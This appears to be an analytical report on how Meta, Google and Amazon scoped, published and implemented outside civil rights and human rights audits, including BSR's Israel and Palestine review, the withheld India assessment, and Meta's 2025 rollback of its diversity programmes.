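The choice of a rapid review limited what BSR examined. It looked at one month and did not explore Meta's wider role in Israel and Palestine, yet some of the causes it identified were not specific to that month. Meta had a classifier, an algorithm that flags posts likely to break the rules, for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. BSR also suspected that Arabic classifiers made more errors with the Palestinian dialect and that Meta sent some posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. It said Meta should investigate these possible causes further.

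BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, but it couldn't say what rate of removal would have been fair because nobody had data on how often posts in either language broke the rules. Meta also didn't record which groups hate speech targeted, so BSR couldn't tell whether antisemitic posts had increased on Meta's platforms.

A full HRIA would also have started without these records, since they didn't exist, but a longer project might have had time to create some of them, for instance by asking fluent speakers to judge a large sample of posts. BSR warned that its conclusions were only as good as the information Meta and others had provided, and that readers should not consider them an audit.

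### The case for a narrow review

A company can argue that a narrow scope makes a review faster, deeper and easier to act on, but the evidence on speed is mixed. BSR's work took about seven months, much less than the other three audits. But Amazon's audit of one part of its workforce took longer than Google's audit of employees, products and philanthropy. Amazon announced its audit in April 2022 and received the final report in August 2024.

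The argument that a narrow scope allows more depth is stronger. Paul, Weiss could survey thousands of people because it was studying one workforce in one country, and BSR could trace how Meta's systems handled a single hashtag. Murphy and Cacace had nine topics and could not examine all of them thoroughly.

Narrow reviews can also produce more usable advice. BSR recommended that Meta staff approve any keyword that an outside contractor wants to block. Meta could assign that task to a team, and an outsider with access could check whether the team had done it. WilmerHale, whose review covered much more, recommended that Google continue building "a mature, sustainable governance framework" for civil rights issues in AI, which is so broad that almost any amount of work could count as following it.

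None of this shows that the company should choose the narrow question. Amazon could have let employees or civil rights groups pick the part of its business that most needed an audit, and Paul, Weiss could still have studied it closely. When the company chooses, it can pick a real, manageable subject that is less threatening than the others.

### The business-model objection

Critics of Meta worried that its human rights work avoided the most important subject altogether. When the company published its first annual human rights report in 2022, Amnesty International objected that it had left out the root cause of the harm, its business model. (Amnesty also criticised Meta for publishing only a summary of its India assessment.)

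The argument starts from how Meta makes money. Meta sells targeted advertising, which gives it a reason to keep people on its platforms and to collect as much personal data as it can, threatening their privacy. Amnesty argued that Meta's algorithms amplify hateful content to hold users' attention and sell more advertising. As evidence of the danger, it cited UN experts who found that Facebook played a role in the dehumanisation of Rohingya Muslims in Myanmar before and during the military's violence in 2017. If Amnesty is right, a company that reviews only its moderation will learn how well it removes hateful posts, but not how its own systems help to spread them.

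Amnesty was criticising Meta's own report, but the objection also applies to the reviews that companies commissioned. None of BSR's 21 recommendations concerned targeted advertising or the ranking of posts to keep users engaged. Murphy and Cacace devoted a chapter to advertising, and WilmerHale examined how Google collects and uses data for ads. But both reviews concentrated on discrimination, such as whether advertisers could exclude people from seeing a job ad because of their age, rather than on the broader question of whether tracking people for profit threatens their rights.

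BSR traced many of the errors in May 2021 to causes other than the business model, including US counterterrorism law, a shortage of Arabic and Hebrew speakers, and the badly managed block list. Meta could have made the same mistakes without targeted advertising, so BSR's review was worth doing even if Amnesty's criticism is correct.

But an auditor with inside access could test the claim about algorithms. Meta could let an auditor compare how far hateful posts spread when its systems rank posts for engagement and when they don't. Outsiders can't easily run that experiment, and BSR's review did not include it.

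## How much of what the auditors found was published?

The companies decided how much of each audit to publish, though advocates, the Oversight Board and the press sometimes influenced them. What they published ranged from complete reports to a four-page summary.

| Review | What the company published | When |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, civil rights | Three reports by the auditors | December 2018, mid-2019 and July 2020 |
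| Airbnb, civil rights | Murphy's report | September 2016 |
| Meta, Myanmar | Full report | 2018 |
| Meta, encrypted messaging | Full report and a response | April 2022 |
| Meta, Israel and Palestine | BSR's findings and recommendations, and a response | September 2022 |
| Google, civil rights | WilmerHale's report, without confidential material | March 2023 |
| Meta, Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Cambodia | Summaries with recommendations, and responses | May 2020 |
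| Meta, Philippines | Summary and a response | December 2021 |
| Amazon, hourly workforce | Amazon's own summary | 2024 |
| Meta, India | Four-page summary by Meta, without the recommendations | July 2022 |

### Full reports and summaries

Facebook had not promised to publish its civil rights audit, but under pressure from advocates it released two interim reports as well as the final one. The interim reports were especially useful because civil rights groups could read them and object while the auditors were still working.

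Meta also published two human rights assessments in full, according to its first annual human rights report (2022). One covered Facebook's effects in Myanmar, and the other covered Meta's plan to extend end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, across its messaging apps. For Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Cambodia, Meta released only executive summaries, but it included the recommendations and its responses to them. The Philippines summary came out 17 months after the assessors finished their work.

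Meta has published damaging assessments as well as flattering ones. It released BSR's review of Israel and Palestine, and it released the report on Myanmar, a subject as embarrassing for the company as almost any other. Of the three reports, only the one on encryption is consistent with Meta publishing only flattering assessments, since BSR found many benefits in a plan that Meta already favoured.

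### Publishing findings without accepting them

The Oversight Board asked Meta to make the Israel and Palestine report and its conclusions public. Meta promised to release it in the first quarter of 2022 and then delayed it twice, according to Access Now's *Meta's Treatment of the India Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2022), a letter from rights groups working in Arabic-speaking countries. Meta could not have met the first date, because BSR was still at work. The groups feared that Meta would never release the report. A month after their letter, Meta published BSR's findings and replied to each recommendation.

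In a footnote to its reply, Meta wrote that publication "should not be construed as an admission, agreement with, or acceptance of" any of BSR's findings. Meta applied the same disclaimer to BSR's methods and to any step Meta took that matched a recommendation. Yet in the same document, Meta committed to carrying out many of the recommendations.

The footnote makes sense for a company that might be sued, because an opponent could use an admission of harm in court. But it leaves readers unable to tell which findings Meta disputes. Meta would have been more informative if it had explained any disagreement with BSR's conclusion about Palestinian users' freedom of expression, rather than declining to accept any of the findings.

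Meta used almost the same disclaimer in its India summary. It is probably routine legal caution, because Meta attached it to a report it published as well as to one it withheld. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 called the India wording "telling" in *Meta*, but the disclaimer isn't good evidence that the India findings were unusually bad.

### Google's late disclosure

Google kept its audit secret for about 18 months. On March 3, 2023, journalists reported that the company had hired WilmerHale to conduct it (The Washington Post, *Google conducting civil rights audit, caving to years of pressure*). Hours later, Google released the report "without fanfare" by adding it to the bottom of its human rights page (AllSides, *Google releases civil rights review, caving to years of pressure*, 2023).

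WilmerHale dated its report the same day. Google may have been about to publish it anyway or have rushed it out because of the story. On the same web page, Google now says that it "conducted and released" a voluntary audit, which is true but leaves out the order of events.

Google eventually published a substantial report, so the secrecy mattered most during the audit. Color Of Change spent part of that time campaigning for an audit that had already begun. A group that doesn't know about an audit can't send the auditors evidence or argue about what they should examine.

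Amazon announced its audit at the start and reported the findings in a summary it wrote itself. Readers of that summary have to rely on Amazon's account of what the auditor concluded.

### The India assessment

Meta published less about its assessment in India, its largest market by users, than about any of the others. Meta says it commissioned the study in late 2019, after civil society groups criticised its rules and its moderation of posts in the country. Foley Hoag, a US law firm with a human rights practice, began work in March 2020.

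Foley Hoag interviewed 40 activists, academics and journalists without giving their names to Meta. It also surveyed more than 2,000 people and reviewed Meta's policies and some of the content on its platforms. Some rights groups worried that the firm would be lenient because one of its human rights lawyers was married to Facebook's head of security policy. Menn and Shih (2023) reported this in a Washington Post investigation reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

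In November 2021, groups that had given evidence to the law firm told The Wall Street Journal that Facebook's human rights team had narrowed the draft report's scope and was delaying it (*Facebook Is Stifling Independent Report on Its Impact in India*, 2021). Ratik Asokan of India Civil Watch International said, "They are trying to kill it." He said the company had raised technical objections through the law firm, such as changing the report's definition of hate speech.

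A Facebook spokesperson answered that the goal was "to be thorough, not to meet an arbitrary deadline", according to IANS's *Facebook suppressing report on hate speech probe in India* (2021). Gare Smith of Foley Hoag later cited the difficulty of studying a country as large and diverse as India, The Express Tribune reported.

The groups had a reason to be suspicious, but they weren't present when Meta and Foley Hoag discussed the draft. Clients often check drafts for factual errors, and without seeing the different versions, outsiders can't tell whether Meta was correcting the report or weakening it. The delay is easier to judge. Meta blamed COVID-19 for some of the project's limitations, but it also said the research ended on June 30, 2021, so the pandemic can't easily explain why another year passed before the company published anything.

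In January 2022, 21 organisations, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, asked Meta to release the complete, unredacted assessment. Their letter, APC's *Release of the Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in India* (2022), also objected to Meta's human rights team having any part in shaping the assessment. Meta responded with a summary that July. According to TIME, rights groups had by then been waiting for nearly two years.

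Meta summarised Foley Hoag's assessment in four pages of its 83-page human rights report. It wrote that Foley Hoag had noted "the potential for Meta's platforms to be connected to" human rights risks caused by third parties. The most contentious allegation was that Facebook favoured India's ruling party when moderating posts. Meta wrote that the assessors had heard claims of bias but had not assessed whether it existed. The summary named the broad areas that the recommendations covered, such as content moderation and oversight, but did not include the recommendations or say how many there were.

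Meta told Human Rights Watch that it had no plans to publish anything more on the assessment. Human Rights Watch complained in *Meta and Hate Speech in India* that Meta had not explained why the assessors did not examine the question of bias. It also said that Meta had made no commitments to change its policies or practices in response. The second claim is slightly overstated, because Meta did list some plans, including expanding a programme that directs people who search for hateful terms to organisations that can help. But readers could not match those plans to Foley Hoag's advice.

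People briefed on the full document later told Menn and Shih that Foley Hoag had found that Facebook left up dozens of pages calling Muslims rapists and terrorists, even after users reported them. They said the firm also found that Facebook had let incendiary speech spread before the Delhi riots of 2020, in which more than 50 people died, most of them Muslims. The firm attributed the failures partly to a shortage of local experts and to the use of American speech standards in a country whose laws restrict attacks on religion more tightly.

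This second-hand account differs greatly from Meta's summary, which emphasised the behaviour of third parties. Menn and Shih also reported that Foley Hoag had recommended publishing the report, and that Meta strictly limited which executives could read it. If so, this restriction may have kept the findings from some people who could have acted on them.

Meta (2022) defended the summary in a reply to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, writing that no other technology company had publicly released insights and actions from human rights work on a particular country. This was a fair point, because a company that never commissions an assessment avoids this kind of criticism. But Meta had already published more about other assessments. Access Now's *Meta must disclose India's Human Rights Impact Assessment* contrasted the four pages on India with 62 on Myanmar and more than 100 on encryption.

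Investors also failed to get the report released. In a letter published by Ekō (2023) before Meta's annual meeting in May 2023, rights groups urged shareholders to support a proposal about alleged bias in India and called on the company to disclose the findings. Shareholders rejected the proposal (Waghre and Panjiar, 2023, *CSOs claim Meta is failing to address hate speech, human rights risks*).

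### Meta's security reason

Meta said it withheld the full report because publishing it could put people in danger. Iain Levine, a senior human rights adviser at the company, told rights groups in private briefings that the human rights team had wanted to publish more. According to recordings described in *Meta Officials Cite Security Concerns for Failing to Release Full India Hate-Speech Study* (2022), Levine said the decision came from "the highest levels of the company" and was based on internal and external advice. Meta cited Principle 21(c) of the UN Guiding Principles, under which a company's disclosures should not put its staff or the people affected at risk.

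In early 2021 India's government threatened to jail employees of Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter because the companies were reluctant to comply with its demands for data and the removal of posts about farmers' protests. *India Threatens Jail for Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter Employees* (2021) reports that at least some of the written warnings cited specific employees in India, according to people familiar with the warnings. That May, police visited Twitter's offices after it labelled a ruling-party spokesman's tweet as manipulated. Twitter said it was concerned about its staff (DW, *Why are Twitter and WhatsApp miffed with India?*, 2021).

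Facebook's staff were afraid too. When investigators in the United States wanted to delete a network of fake accounts run by an Indian army unit, employees in Delhi warned that they themselves could be arrested and charged with treason. Two former executives told Menn and Shih they believed the fear was genuine, though the authorities never took legal action against those employees. A report accusing Facebook of tolerating calls for violence by the ruling party's allies could plausibly have provoked the same government.

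Meta took a different approach in other dangerous countries. It published the Myanmar assessment in full, and it released the recommendations for Cambodia even though COVID-19 and the security situation there kept it from briefing the people affected. These cases weaken Meta's argument but don't refute it, because the risk depends on how many employees a government can reach, and Meta had many at its Delhi office.

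Safety doesn't explain everything Meta left out. Menn and Shih reported that Foley Hoag advised the company to appoint a vice president for human rights and hire more people who understood India's cultures. Publishing that advice seems unlikely to have led to anyone's arrest.

Meta had other reasons to withhold the report. Publishing damaging findings could have hurt its business in India, and Foley Hoag had done the work under legal privilege, which Meta might have wanted to keep. Any of these reasons might have been enough on its own, so outsiders can't tell how much safety mattered in Meta's decision.

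### Safer ways to disclose

ARTICLE 19 proposed that Meta publish all of Foley Hoag's findings and recommendations except what it strictly had to remove to protect people. The proposal relied on 21(b), the part of the same UN principle that calls for enough information to judge a company's response.

Redaction would have worked well for the recommendations and for general problems such as the lack of local expertise, but less well for findings about the ruling party, because the government would recognise itself even if Meta removed every name. Publishing those findings in any readable form might have been dangerous.

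Meta could still have shown the whole report to someone it trusted. The groups in Arabic-speaking countries wanted Meta to let organisations that contribute to an assessment review all of its findings, including those Meta can't publish. That would have been fair to the contributors, but a leak would have been likely with so many readers, and Indian activists who held a copy might have become targets themselves.

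A single body outside India would have been safer. Meta and Google already belong to the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and outside groups that promotes free expression and privacy. Google says an independent party periodically assesses its practices for the initiative, which then publishes the assessment. An organisation like this could have read Foley Hoag's report in confidence and told the public how many recommendations it contained and whether Meta's summary was fair. Meta might have objected that it would lose legal privilege by sharing the report, but it could have commissioned the work without privilege.

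Access Now and the other signatories also asked Meta to publish the terms of its contracts with assessors, including who has the authority to release a report. Publishing the terms would have endangered nobody, and Foley Hoag's interviewees would have known before they agreed to help that Meta could keep the results to itself.

### What outsiders lose

When a company keeps an auditor's recommendations secret, outsiders can't tell how many it carried out. Readers can ask what Meta did about each of BSR's recommendations on Israel and Palestine, but they have no such list for India. The public record there would look much the same whether Meta had followed all of Foley Hoag's advice or none of it. Access Now pointed out that investors have the same problem when they use these assessments to judge whether a company is meeting its responsibilities.

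The people who gave evidence also can't check how it was used. Ritumbra Manuvie, a legal scholar who runs the Dutch human rights group The London Story, told TIME that the group had clearly warned Foley Hoag that Facebook was helping fringe groups to organise, hunt down interfaith couples and publish their private details. Meta's four-page summary didn't mention the warning, and Manuvie could not tell whether Foley Hoag had left it out of its report or Meta had left it out of the summary. Foley Hoag had kept its interviewees anonymous, so anyone else who wanted to complain publicly about being misrepresented would have had to identify themselves.

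## How many recommendations did the companies carry out?

Meta reported carrying out 65 of the 117 items from Facebook's civil rights audit (56%) by November 2021, and 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations on Israel and Palestine (76%) by June 2025. Google and Amazon don't appear to have published similar counts.

Meta judged its own response to both reviews, and for each it changed its categories between counts. The only count by an assessor is BSR's follow-up to its advice on the design of the Oversight Board.

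| Review | Date of count | Items | Reported result | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, civil rights | November 2021 | 117 | 65 implemented, 42 in progress or ongoing, 8 under evaluation, 2 declined | Meta |
| Facebook, civil rights | 2023 | 117 | 97 implemented or ongoing, 11 in progress, 3 under evaluation, 6 declined | Meta |
| Meta on Israel and Palestine | June 2025 | 21 | 16 "fully implemented", 1 in progress, 4 with no further action | Meta |
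| Oversight Board's design | 2020 | 34 | 17 with good progress, 9 with partial progress, 5 not yet determined, 3 not yet addressed | BSR |

### Two counts of the Facebook audit

Meta (2021) published its first count 16 months after the auditors' final report. The company's new civil rights team listed all 117 items in an appendix with the status of each, so readers can check the totals, which match the list.

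Roy Austin, whom Meta had hired as vice president for civil rights in January 2021, published the next count in 2023. In *An Update on Meta's Civil Rights Progress*, he reported that Meta had implemented 97 of the 117 items or was doing them as ongoing work. That is 83%, which looks like a large improvement on the earlier 56%.

The two percentages measure different things because Meta grouped ongoing work with unfinished work in 2021 but with finished work in 2023. Austin's example of ongoing work was Meta's consultation of outside experts on AI bias, which he said had to continue. Meta had listed that item as "in progress or ongoing" in 2021, so it could move into the higher category without being finished. Anywhere from none to all of the 32 additional items might be newly completed work.

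The only fair way to compare 2021 with 2023 is to combine the items Meta had finished with those it was working on. That total was 107 in 2021 and 108 in 2023. The number under evaluation fell from eight to three, and the number declined rose from two to six. If no items moved in other directions, Meta decided on five recommendations and declined four of them. Austin didn't publish a new list, so readers can't tell which ones.

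This comparison leaves out work that went from under way to finished, such as Meta's civil rights training. Meta was still developing the training in 2021. It launched the training for all employees in July 2022, and more than 50,000 had taken it by the time of Austin's update.

### What the 117 items were

Some of the 117 items were steps that Meta had already taken or was taking when the auditors wrote, rather than recommendations. Meta's team compiled the items from the auditors' three reports. The appendix calls every item an "action", which makes it hard to separate recommendations from existing work.

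Six items are worded as things Facebook had already done, such as raising the status of its chief diversity officer and removing posts that broke its voting and census rules. Others restate legal obligations, including the terms of a settlement with content moderators who had sued. One of the 65 items Meta marked as implemented was to continue consulting its auditors, Murphy and Relman Colfax.

Meta had a reasonable case for including work done during the audit, because leaving it out would understate the audit's influence. Murphy and Cacace advised the company for two years, and some of the changes it made in that time probably came from them. But because the 56% includes this work, it doesn't measure how much of the auditors' remaining advice Meta followed after they had finished, though many readers would understand it that way.

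The count also gives every item the same weight. Hiring a census consultant counts as one item, and so does a recommendation that would have required every team building AI models to follow company-wide rules against bias, and Meta to test its existing algorithms regularly. A company could reach a high implementation rate by doing the small items first.

The totals also depend on how Meta divided the work. It counted several duties from a settlement over discriminatory advertising as one item, including a new system for housing, job and credit ads, a searchable collection of housing ads, and staff training. But it split attaching voting information to posts into three items and marked all three as implemented. Someone else could have divided the same reports into 90 or 150 items and calculated a different rate.

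Meta's progress varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Items | Implemented by November 2021 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and census | 37 | 31 | 84% |
| Accountability within the company | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| Content moderation | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| Diversity and inclusion | 21 | 9 | 43% |
| Algorithmic bias | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| Advertising | 6 | 0 | 0% |

Elections and the census account for almost half of the 65 implemented items. Without them, Meta had implemented 34 of 80, or about 43%. Many of the election items were specific and had a deadline, such as opening an operations centre by the end of 2019, which probably made them easier to finish. Meta acknowledged in a footnote that some of these measures were no longer active after the 2020 election but didn't identify them. It was fair to count temporary measures that had served their purpose, but readers can't assume that an "implemented"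 measure was still in force, even before any later reversals.

The zeros for advertising and algorithmic bias look worse than they are, because several of those items are continuing duties with no end point, such as meeting regularly with the groups that had sued Facebook over discriminatory ads. But Meta classified continuing duties inconsistently. It marked "continue to promote census participation" as implemented, but listed continuing to hold workshops on algorithmic fairness as in progress or ongoing.

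The categories confused at least one news outlet. Engadget's *Meta is still working on changes recommended* reported that Meta had implemented some of the changes on algorithmic bias and gave outside experts and a more diverse AI team as examples, but Meta had listed both as in progress or ongoing.

The count leaves out some of the auditors' concerns. Murphy and Cacace made no specific recommendations on privacy, so Meta reported on that subject separately. None of the 117 items mentions the exemption of politicians from fact-checking, which the auditors had strongly criticised, so Meta could have completed the entire list and kept the exemption.

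One recommendation addressed the dispute over President Trump's posts about mail-in ballots. It was that Meta should interpret its voter interference rules as banning posts that call official voting methods or ballots illegal or fraudulent. Meta marked this as implemented, but elsewhere in the same report it described labeling posts that claimed lawful voting methods would lead to fraud, which suggests that it left at least some of them up. Readers can't tell from the word "implemented" how far Meta's new interpretation went.

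### What Meta had not agreed to by 2021

Meta was still evaluating eight items in November 2021. Two of them would have made measures against AI bias compulsory: the set of company-wide rules and tests, and training for every team that builds algorithms.

Five more asked for data or openness. The auditors wanted Meta to:

- make its decisions on appeals more transparent and consistent
- measure how quickly it removed events that broke its rules, and whether the speed depended on the group under attack
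- report which groups were the targets of the hate speech it removed
- publish evidence on whether its diversity programmes worked
- disclose more about voter suppression, including which groups it targeted.

The last of the eight concerned politicians. Facebook banned calls to exclude people from political participation because of characteristics such as race or religion. The auditors wanted the ban to apply to politicians' posts even when Facebook considered them newsworthy.

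Meta declined two recommendations outright. The auditors had asked it to send users' reports of voter interference to human reviewers, and to let users appeal if a reviewer found no violation. Meta replied that the vast majority of such reports concerned posts that didn't break its rules, and that reviewing them all could slow the removal of posts that did. The objection is sensible, but Meta gave no figures to support it.

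Meta's reluctance to adopt binding rules went beyond the two items on AI. It said it had implemented an item to include the vice president for civil rights when staff referred difficult policy decisions to the company's leaders. A similar item would have *required* that the vice president have a say in key decisions about posts, and Meta listed it as in progress.

Meta also listed "comprehensive and mandatory" civil rights screening of all products as in progress, but a footnote said it hadn't decided whether the screening would be mandatory. That item arguably belonged with those under evaluation, because a mandatory requirement was the main thing the auditors had asked for. In 2023 Austin reported that Meta had begun piloting its framework for reviewing products, but did not say that teams had to use it.

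### Israel and Palestine: 16, 14 or 12 out of 21

The results of BSR's review are easier to track because Meta responded to each of the 21 recommendations and then published three annual updates. When the review came out, Meta promised to implement ten of the recommendations, partly implement four, and assess whether another six were feasible, and it declined one (Sissons, 2022, *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta’s Human Rights Impact*).

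Meta (2023) reported five recommendations as complete by the end of June 2023, and Meta (2024) reported ten as complete one year later. In its final update, published in December 2025, Meta said it had "fully implemented" 16.

Only two of the six recommendations added since 2024 were newly completed. Meta had moved the other four from a category called "no further updates", which combined recommendations it had rejected with those it said it already met. Meta disclosed the move in a footnote and said the new arrangement was easier to understand.

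The change has some merit, because a company that already does what an assessor recommends hasn't rejected the advice. But most of the rise from 48% in the 2024 table to 76% in the 2025 table came from the recount. The change also departed from Meta's usual practice. The final update says it uses the same categories as Meta's tracker for advice from the Oversight Board, but in June 2026, Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* still defined "no further updates" as including work that the company already did.

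| What counts as carried out | Number | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Meta calls "fully implemented" | 16 | 76% |
| The same, without the two measures that Meta described from the start as existing practice | 14 | 67% |
| Everything except the four recommendations added by the recount | 12 | 57% |

The 76% is the share of BSR's recommendations that Meta says it now meets, whether or not the review was the reason. The 57% comes closer to measuring what the review achieved, because it leaves out the four recommendations that Meta says it had already met when it responded. It is still inexact, because the 12 recommendations it counts include the one on Hebrew classifiers, and Meta had already launched a Hebrew classifier when it responded.

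On the other hand, 57% may be too low. Two of the four recounted recommendations were for tighter control of the block list that had hidden #AlAqsa. In the final update, Meta said it had taken all four measures "prior to the due diligence", but in September 2022, five months after BSR finished its work, Meta wrote that it had "now implemented" both changes to the block list.

Meta may have fixed the list soon after the mistake in May 2021, or only after BSR began asking about it. If BSR's work prompted the changes, they count as results of the review, and 67% is the better figure. The remaining two recommendations were to check the accuracy of Meta's Arabic enforcement and to monitor errors during a crisis. Meta said in 2022 that it already did both, and BSR had noted that the accuracy checks were under way.

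### What Meta counted as complete

Meta used the heading "fully implemented", but it counted a recommendation as complete once it had finished "full or partial implementation" of its commitments. It had promised to carry out three of the 16 recommendations only in part. One of these was for Meta to prepare a public statement on how it understood its obligations under US counterterrorism law. When Meta marked it complete in 2023, it described consultations and briefings but no public statement.

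BSR's wording also made some recommendations easy to complete. For example, BSR asked Meta only to review whether its rule on dangerous organisations should keep covering praise of them, or just support and representation. Meta held the review and marked the recommendation complete in 2023, before changing the rule. In January 2024 it replaced the ban on "praise" with one on "glorification", which it described as more nuanced and proportionate, but it did not limit the rule to support and representation.

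Other completed work was more substantial. Meta launched a classifier to detect hostile speech in Hebrew. In November 2024 it introduced a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. It also developed a way for international courts to ask it to keep evidence for longer. The last two went beyond what Meta had agreed to in 2022, which was only to study whether they were feasible.

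Each recommendation can be traced from Meta's original promise to its status in June 2025:

| Promise in September 2022 | Number | Complete | In progress | No further action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implement | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Implement in part | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Assess feasibility | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| No further action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

By its own account, Meta mostly kept its word. It abandoned none of the ten recommendations it had promised to implement, though it had called four of them already done by 2023.

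Outside groups were less satisfied. ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), a letter from 12 civil society organisations, acknowledged that Meta had made important improvements. But the groups said that Meta's work on Hebrew classifiers was incomplete and that it had made too little progress on openness about enforcement. Meta had marked the recommendations on both issues complete a year earlier.

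The disagreement over Hebrew is partly about what counts as completing a recommendation. BSR had asked Meta to "continue work on having functioning Hebrew classifiers", and Meta had launched one and said it would keep improving it. The groups asked for accuracy figures as evidence that it worked. Meta's update gave none, so outsiders could confirm only that Meta said it had a classifier, not that it worked well.

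Human Rights Watch went further in December 2023 and concluded that Meta had not delivered on its promises. It based this conclusion on how Meta treated posts about Palestine after the October 7 attacks, rather than on a check of each recommendation. Even by Meta's own count, ten of the 21 recommendations were still in progress in June 2023.

### The kinds of advice Meta didn't follow

Five recommendations on Israel and Palestine remained undone in Meta's final update. They were to:

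- give users more specific reasons when Meta penalises them
- publish key parts of the guidance that moderators use
- disclose how often governments report posts that are legal but may break Meta's rules
- track how much hate speech targets particular groups
- fund public research on counterterrorism law and social media.

Meta was still working on the disclosure of government reports and had dropped the other four.

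The five recommendations that Meta didn't complete all concern disclosure, data or research, like most of the items it was still evaluating in 2021. By a rough count, nine of BSR's 21 recommendations asked Meta to disclose something, measure something or pay for research. Meta completed four of those nine, including the two it said it already did, and all of the other 12. One or two recommendations could go in either group, but moving them wouldn't change the result much.

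Meta acted on some requests for openness. By 2021 it had made political advertising more transparent and had created a page explaining its voting and census policies. The requests it put off were more often for information that would let outsiders see how well its moderation worked, or whom it failed to protect.

Two sets of reviewers asked Meta for much the same data on hate speech. Murphy and Cacace wanted it to report which groups were targeted, and BSR wanted it to track attacks by characteristic, for instance by separating antisemitic from Islamophobic posts. Meta told BSR in 2022 that this was hard to measure and risked profiling. By 2024 it had tested a way to compare users' experiences by race and was exploring other options. In 2025 it dropped the work, citing a lack of resources and the need to prioritise broader policy changes.

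Cost and difficulty explain part of the pattern. Governments send their requests in many formats, and Meta says it needs new systems to count the posts it removes in response. That is believable, although Meta has been promising those figures since 2021. Producing better data also takes continuing work, while a new rule may need less attention once it is in place.

But the moderators' guidance already existed. BSR had recommended publishing only the parts that people couldn't use to evade the rules, and Meta still refused, offering to update its public rules instead. Funding research would have taken money but no new systems. Meta declined because it did not want to fund legal guidance for other companies. In both cases, Meta seems to have refused because it disagreed with the recommendation or disliked the consequences, not because the work was too hard.

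There is less evidence on binding rules, because BSR asked for few of them. Its review therefore can't show whether Meta was still avoiding them in 2025. When BSR asked for a binding rule on approving keywords for the block list, Meta adopted it. But that was a narrow procedure for a known fault, a much smaller commitment than compulsory checks on every AI model the company builds.

### Promises on the Philippines and encryption

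For two other reviews, the figures that Meta gives on its human rights page are promises and shouldn't be read as results:

| Review | Recommendations | Implement | Implement in part | Assess feasibility | No further action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 40 | 24 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Encrypted messaging | 45 | 34 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Meta promised to carry out 60% of the recommendations on the Philippines in full, and 76% of those on encryption. It says it has implemented 76% of the recommendations on Israel and Palestine, the same share that it only promised to carry out on encryption.

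Meta's record on Israel and Palestine is only limited evidence that it kept most of these promises too, because that review attracted unusual attention from the Oversight Board and rights groups, and Meta had to answer for it every year. The higher rate for encryption is unsurprising, since Meta already wanted to expand encryption and BSR mostly recommended ways to do it safely.

### BSR's count of its own advice

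In 2019 Meta commissioned BSR to advise on how the planned Oversight Board could respect human rights, and BSR made 34 recommendations. About a year later the board asked BSR to check their progress. BSR found good progress on 17, partial progress on nine, and none yet on three. It said it was too early to judge the other five.

BSR described progress more cautiously than Meta did. It didn't call any recommendation complete, and it left some undetermined because they depended on how the board would operate in practice. According to the Oversight Board, "partial progress" meant that key elements of a recommendation were on track, so a recommendation could get that label before anyone had carried it out.

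The board had not addressed three of the recommendations. One called for a "user advocate" to help people make their case, which the board had no immediate plans to create. The other two would have required changes to its charter.

The result is useful, but it can't serve as a check on Meta's other counts because it mainly measures the board's progress rather than the company's. BSR also compared its advice with the board's charter, bylaws and procedures when the board had only just announced its first cases. It acknowledged that the true test would be the experience of people who used the board, and recommended another review once there was enough of it to study. BSR wasn't neutral either, since it was assessing how well its own advice had fared. Even so, it reported good progress on only half of its recommendations.

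### No counts from Google or Amazon

WilmerHale's advice to Google included steps against misinformation and hate speech, as Reuters' *Civil rights audit at Google proposes better tackling of hate speech, misinformation* (2023) reported. Google doesn't appear to have published a list of the steps it took. It says that senior managers oversee its civil rights and human rights work and regularly update a committee of Alphabet's board, so the directors, unlike the public, may know how much of the advice Google has followed.

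Amazon released the results of its audit on the Friday before Labor Day in 2024, without a press announcement, according to HR Brew. In its online account of the audit, Amazon did not say how many recommendations Paul, Weiss had made or how many it had accepted. It linked to what it called the full report, so an outsider could try to compile a list of the recommendations, but Amazon appears not to have published a later update to compare the list with.

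As examples of its commitment to improvement, Amazon cited a system that alerts hourly employees to suitable job openings and a translation tool that covers 72 languages. It launched both in 2022, two years before it received the final report, so neither can count as a response to the report's recommendations. The auditors might have suggested them early on, but Amazon didn't say so.

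## Which changes were later reversed, and which lasted?

In January 2025, four and a half years after Facebook's civil rights audit ended, Meta dropped most of its diversity programmes and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Its limits on discriminatory advertising and most of the fixes it made after BSR's Israel and Palestine review seem to have lasted.

### What Meta changed in January 2025

Meta made the changes in one week. On January 7 it said it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and let users add notes to posts instead. It also relaxed its rules on posts about immigration, gender identity and sexual orientation.

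Three days later Janelle Gale, vice president of human resources, told staff in a memo that Meta would stop using its "Diverse Slate Approach", under which managers were supposed to consider candidates from under-represented backgrounds for open jobs. Meta would also wind down its programme for buying from diverse-owned businesses, replace its equity and inclusion training, and no longer have a diversity team. Maxine Williams, chief diversity officer, moved to a new job covering accessibility and engagement. Axios' *Read* (2025) reproduced the memo in full.

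Axios' *Meta kills DEI programs* (2025) listed the end of representation goals as one of five cutbacks, but Gale wrote, without giving a date, that Meta had "previously ended" its goals for women and ethnic minorities.

That evening Roy Austin, the vice president for civil rights, announced that he was leaving, Axios reported. The audit's most senior sponsor, Sheryl Sandberg, who had overseen it and led the civil rights task force, had left her post as chief operating officer in 2022. A week after the memo, Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg had blamed Sandberg for an inclusivity initiative. He no longer seemed to want credit for that kind of work.

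### What became of the civil rights team

Austin's team had nine full-time employees in 2021. Meta called the job of leading it "an incredibly important role for Facebook and for the tech industry", according to *Meta’s head of civil rights is leaving*. In a farewell post, Austin wrote that team members would "continue their work" in different parts of the company.

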